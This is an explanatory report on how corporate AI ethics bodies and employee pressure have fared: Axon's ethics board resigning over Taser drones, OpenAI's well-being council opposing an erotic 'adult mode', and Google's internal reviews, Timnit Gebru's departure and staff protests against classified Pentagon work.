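On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board. Smith had argued that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in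 the public debate about school safety, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. Nine of the twelve board members resigned on 6 June.

Axon halted the project, so the resignations and the publicity around them probably achieved what the vote had not. But the halt was temporary. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice presidents, to review a limited number of products a year. In April 2023 it wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. By then the old board's reports seemed to be gone from Axon's website.

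Better pay, staff support and published reports would probably have made ATEAC more useful, but they would not have stopped Google's leaders from ignoring its advice on a project they badly wanted. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop", because ethical advice is not binding.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members, with expertise in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health). OpenAI had explained in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but the company kept the decisions for itself. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," it wrote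 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

These advisers formally had no more power than ATEAC's, but they had a narrower subject and closer contact with staff. OpenAI had consulted many of them informally before it formed the council, and individual members advised it on which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents whose child might be in distress. OpenAI has since listed only six members on the same page, without explaining the change, so Richardson's complaint about transparency applies to this council too.

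Hours after OpenAI introduced the council's members, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When the company briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the safeguards. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it planned to go ahead anyway.

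The worry about minors was well-founded. OpenAI's age detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

This disagreement did not break up the council. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company was still working with its experts in late February on a feature for naming a trusted contact. A lack of authority therefore does not explain ATEAC's collapse well, though it may be a good reason to expect little from a council that survives.

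In March OpenAI delayed adult mode again and then shelved it indefinitely. In September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also reported that employees had objected and that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Investors, who saw little profit in the feature relative to the risk to OpenAI's reputation, may have been decisive.

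Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called OpenAI's retreat from erotica "a pure business decision" in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). OpenAI closed its video app Sora and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT within days of the retreat, which supports his reading. The company had also known the council's view since January and carried on. If the council's advice made a difference, it may have mattered mainly after the Wall Street Journal made it public in March, shortly before OpenAI shelved the feature.

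## What has checked Google's AI decisions since 2019

When Google ended ATEAC, it promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions". It has since consulted outsiders on particular products and research questions, but does not seem to have set up another standing council. Google's own reviewers and executives still make the decisions, which employees have found harder to change than they did in 2018 and 2019.

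### Outside advice

Later in 2019, Google explained more fully what had gone wrong, writing in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* that it "had not done enough consultation" on the expertise it needed, the council's role, or how it would take the members' views into account. Critics had named similar faults in Google's preparation that April. This explanation is compatible with the one Bhatia gave the Senate that summer, that members were withdrawing.

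In the same update, Google reported more than 100 workshops, conferences, roundtables and other meetings over the previous year, with thousands of participants, and promised to "explore additional forums for external engagement". These meetings reached far more people than a council of eight could. But someone who attends one workshop can't easily find out whether Google used the advice, let alone complain if it didn't.

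The nearest thing to the council's planned first meeting was a human rights assessment that Google commissioned from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit. It concerned Celebrity Recognition, a cloud service that lets media companies find famous people in their film and video archives. BSR warned that customers could turn the service to surveillance. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the product team adopted BSR's recommendations:

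- a narrow definition of "celebrity" and of professionally produced content;
- specific terms of service, and access only for customers Google had vetted;
- a way for celebrities to opt out, and a procedure for grievances.

Customers also cannot add anyone to the list of celebrities, even for private use.

In its *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), the nonprofit BSR described working with Google's staff throughout and cautioned that nobody could eliminate all the risks. BSR later wrote in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that the result had "a significantly lower human rights risk profile". BSR was partly judging its own work, but the restrictions are specific and would make surveillance harder. It also thought that industry standards or regulation might be necessary because other companies sold similar tools.

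Google also created the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, which brings community-based researchers from outside the company into its work on fairness in machine learning. The roundtable is closer than ATEAC was to what Joy Buolamwini had asked for, but it is a research forum, and Google did not describe it as having any say over products.

By 2020 Google was checking products against what it called its approach to facial recognition, but it did not say whether this came from the draft policy that the council was supposed to test. It sold no general-purpose facial recognition service but allowed some narrow uses, such as Face Match, which lets the Nest Hub Max, a home device, recognise members of a household. Google left the feature off by default, stored the face data on the device and tested the system for bias by gender and skin tone.

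Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* reaffirmed the company's decision not to release general-purpose face recognition APIs "despite potential business opportunities". The restriction therefore stayed in place for at least two years without the council. Bryson's question about whether the draft policy covered more than faces still has no public answer.

### Internal review

By 2020 any Google employee could request an internal review of a product, research paper or partnership, and a central team also looked for risky projects. The most difficult cases went to a council of senior executives, who, unlike ATEAC, could change a project substantially or stop it. Google Cloud had two further committees, one for custom deals with customers and one for products in development.

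The executives sometimes used this power to set policy for the whole company. After several reviews of text-to-speech projects, they decided that Google would not release such models as open source, because people could use them to deceive others. But these executives also ran the business, and Google did not publish how many projects they stopped. In its 2019 and 2020 reports, it wrote only that it had reviewed "hundreds" of projects in each reporting period.

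In April 2024 Google moved its reviewers, the Responsible AI teams, from Google Research to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group.

By 2026, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approved the release of new models, and central risk experts and several other forums reviewed the applications built on them. Google also had an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Board members can ask harder questions than an adviser can, but unlike ATEAC's members, they have a duty to the company.

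#### Timnit Gebru's departure

The best-known dispute over internal review concerned a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and were already important to Google's search engine. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had written the paper with colleagues inside and outside the company. In November 2020 managers told her to retract it or remove the authors' names.

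Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she wrote a six-page response and asked for a conversation. A vice president, Megan Kacholia, replied asking her to confirm that she had done as instructed. Gebru left the company on 2 December. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that Gebru maintains Google fired her, while Google maintains she resigned.

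Gebru said an email from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, criticised the paper for gaps and missing literature. She answered that it cited 128 works, that the team had sent it to many of the researchers it cited, and that people she did not know "were given the power to shut down this research".

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling Gebru's dismissal retaliation and censorship. Her team asked Google to offer her a more senior job and asked for apologies from Dean and Kacholia. She did not return. Google wrote in its 2021 update that "a prominent researcher left", which leaves open whether it fired her. It said it had since made its research reviews more consistent and transparent, and had appointed specialists to examine some sensitive departures.

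Even if Google was right about the paper's quality, the case exposed a weakness in internal review. Managers could block the work of people whose job included finding fault with Google's technology. Gebru wanted companies to continue such research, but she thought it needed outside oversight and legal protection for whistleblowers.

#### The 2025 revision and the responsibility team

In February 2025 Google removed pledges to avoid weapons and surveillance that violates international norms from its AI Principles, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, justified the change in a co-written blog post by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the revision.

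The old pledges were loose enough to allow a good deal of military work, but they gave reviewers and employees a specific promise to cite. Without them, someone who objects to a weapons project has to argue from more general principles, and managers can more easily reply that the benefits outweigh the harm.

In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Kent Walker headed global affairs when he announced ATEAC.

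Staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentioned worries about the team's access. A team outside the laboratory might be freer to criticise its models, but it would probably hear about problems later and would work alongside people whose job is to defend Google to governments. The plan also conflicts with the reason Google gave in 2024 for putting such teams inside DeepMind.

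The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation. On 5 August Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, reporting to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) said the changes would speed up model development and let Hassabis concentrate on long-term questions. Their messages to staff did not mention the responsibility team. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw a loss of independence for the whole laboratory.

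Google planned to move the team in early September. The reports date from before then, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the move took place.

### Employee pressure

Meredith Whittaker, who signed on to the campaign against ATEAC as an outside supporter through the AI Now Institute, also worked at Google. On 22 April 2019, she and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused the company of punishing them for organising employees. Kowitt (2019) obtained their letter and reported on it in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*.

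Whittaker wrote that after Google announced the end of the council, it told her that her role would change dramatically and that, to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics at Google and at AI Now. Stapleton wrote that managers demoted her two months after the 2018 walkout and restored her work only after her lawyer intervened. Google denied both claims. "There has been no retaliation here," a spokesperson said, adding that the company commonly reorganised teams and gave people new assignments.

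The timing fits Whittaker's account, but the public evidence is not enough to prove or disprove her claim. The accusation could still have discouraged other employees from organising. When Google staff signed another letter in 2026, a third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

#### The Pentagon contract

The 2026 letter concerned classified military work. Google had returned to defence contracts in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme, and in March 2026 it gave the Pentagon's three million personnel access to Gemini agents for unclassified work. These are AI tools that carry out tasks such as summarising meetings. Google then negotiated to put Gemini on classified networks.

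On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that more than 580 employees, including hundreds of AI researchers and over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a request for Pichai to refuse such work. They argued that Google could not monitor Gemini on networks cut off from the internet, so harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They therefore wanted Google to reject all classified work, whatever limits the Pentagon accepted on paper.

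Google signed a contract allowing "any lawful purpose". In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan (2026) that the number of people who signed in protest grew to around a thousand. Google did not change course.

Under the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a somewhat stronger guarantee on surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

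| Protest | Employees who signed | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | Cancel the contract | Google did not renew it |
| ATEAC, 2019 | 2,476 | Remove James | Google ended the council |
| Gebru's departure, 2020 | More than 2,600 | Condemn her dismissal | Google changed its research reviews; Gebru did not return |
| Classified Pentagon work, 2026 | About 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse the work | Google signed the contract |

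Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, said staff had lost influence because of layoffs and cost-cutting, and because Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The DeepMind researcher added that Google never clearly told staff about the contract, so many of them did not know there was anything to oppose.

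These reasons probably explain some of the drop in signatures. They explain Google's refusal less well, because more employees signed the Gebru petition than the one against James, and Google still did not bring Gebru back. The amount Google stood to lose seems more important. Maven was worth a few million dollars and ending an advisory council cost almost nothing, but The Next Web put the market for classified AI in the tens of billions.

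Refusing the Pentagon's terms had also become risky. When Anthropic rejected the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google could point out that it was not alone, and employees who wanted to leave in protest had fewer places to go.

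In a memo to staff, Google defended its military work, saying it "proudly" worked with the US armed forces and would continue to do so. According to the DeepMind researcher, Google did not explicitly acknowledge the new contract in the memo. The Pentagon had made a more substantial argument in its dispute with Anthropic when it said that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime. On that view, the law and elected governments should set the limits.

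But the law allows more than many people expect. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. An employee could accept that governments should decide and still want Google to refuse this use until lawmakers deal with it.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, describes his attempt to add limits from inside the company. In his own time, he wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He took his concerns to Jeff Dean, by then DeepMind's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wrote that senior managers insisted Google would not give in.

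Turner says nobody evaluated the framework before Google "quietly" signed. This is one side of the story, and he left over the outcome. He also addressed the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms anyway. The objection may be right, but it does not explain why Google would leave a proposal unexamined. Turner also wrote that Hassabis insisted afterwards that the AI Principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the pledges Google had removed the year before.

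Other employees besides Turner also left. By August, several had publicly said they resigned over the contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).
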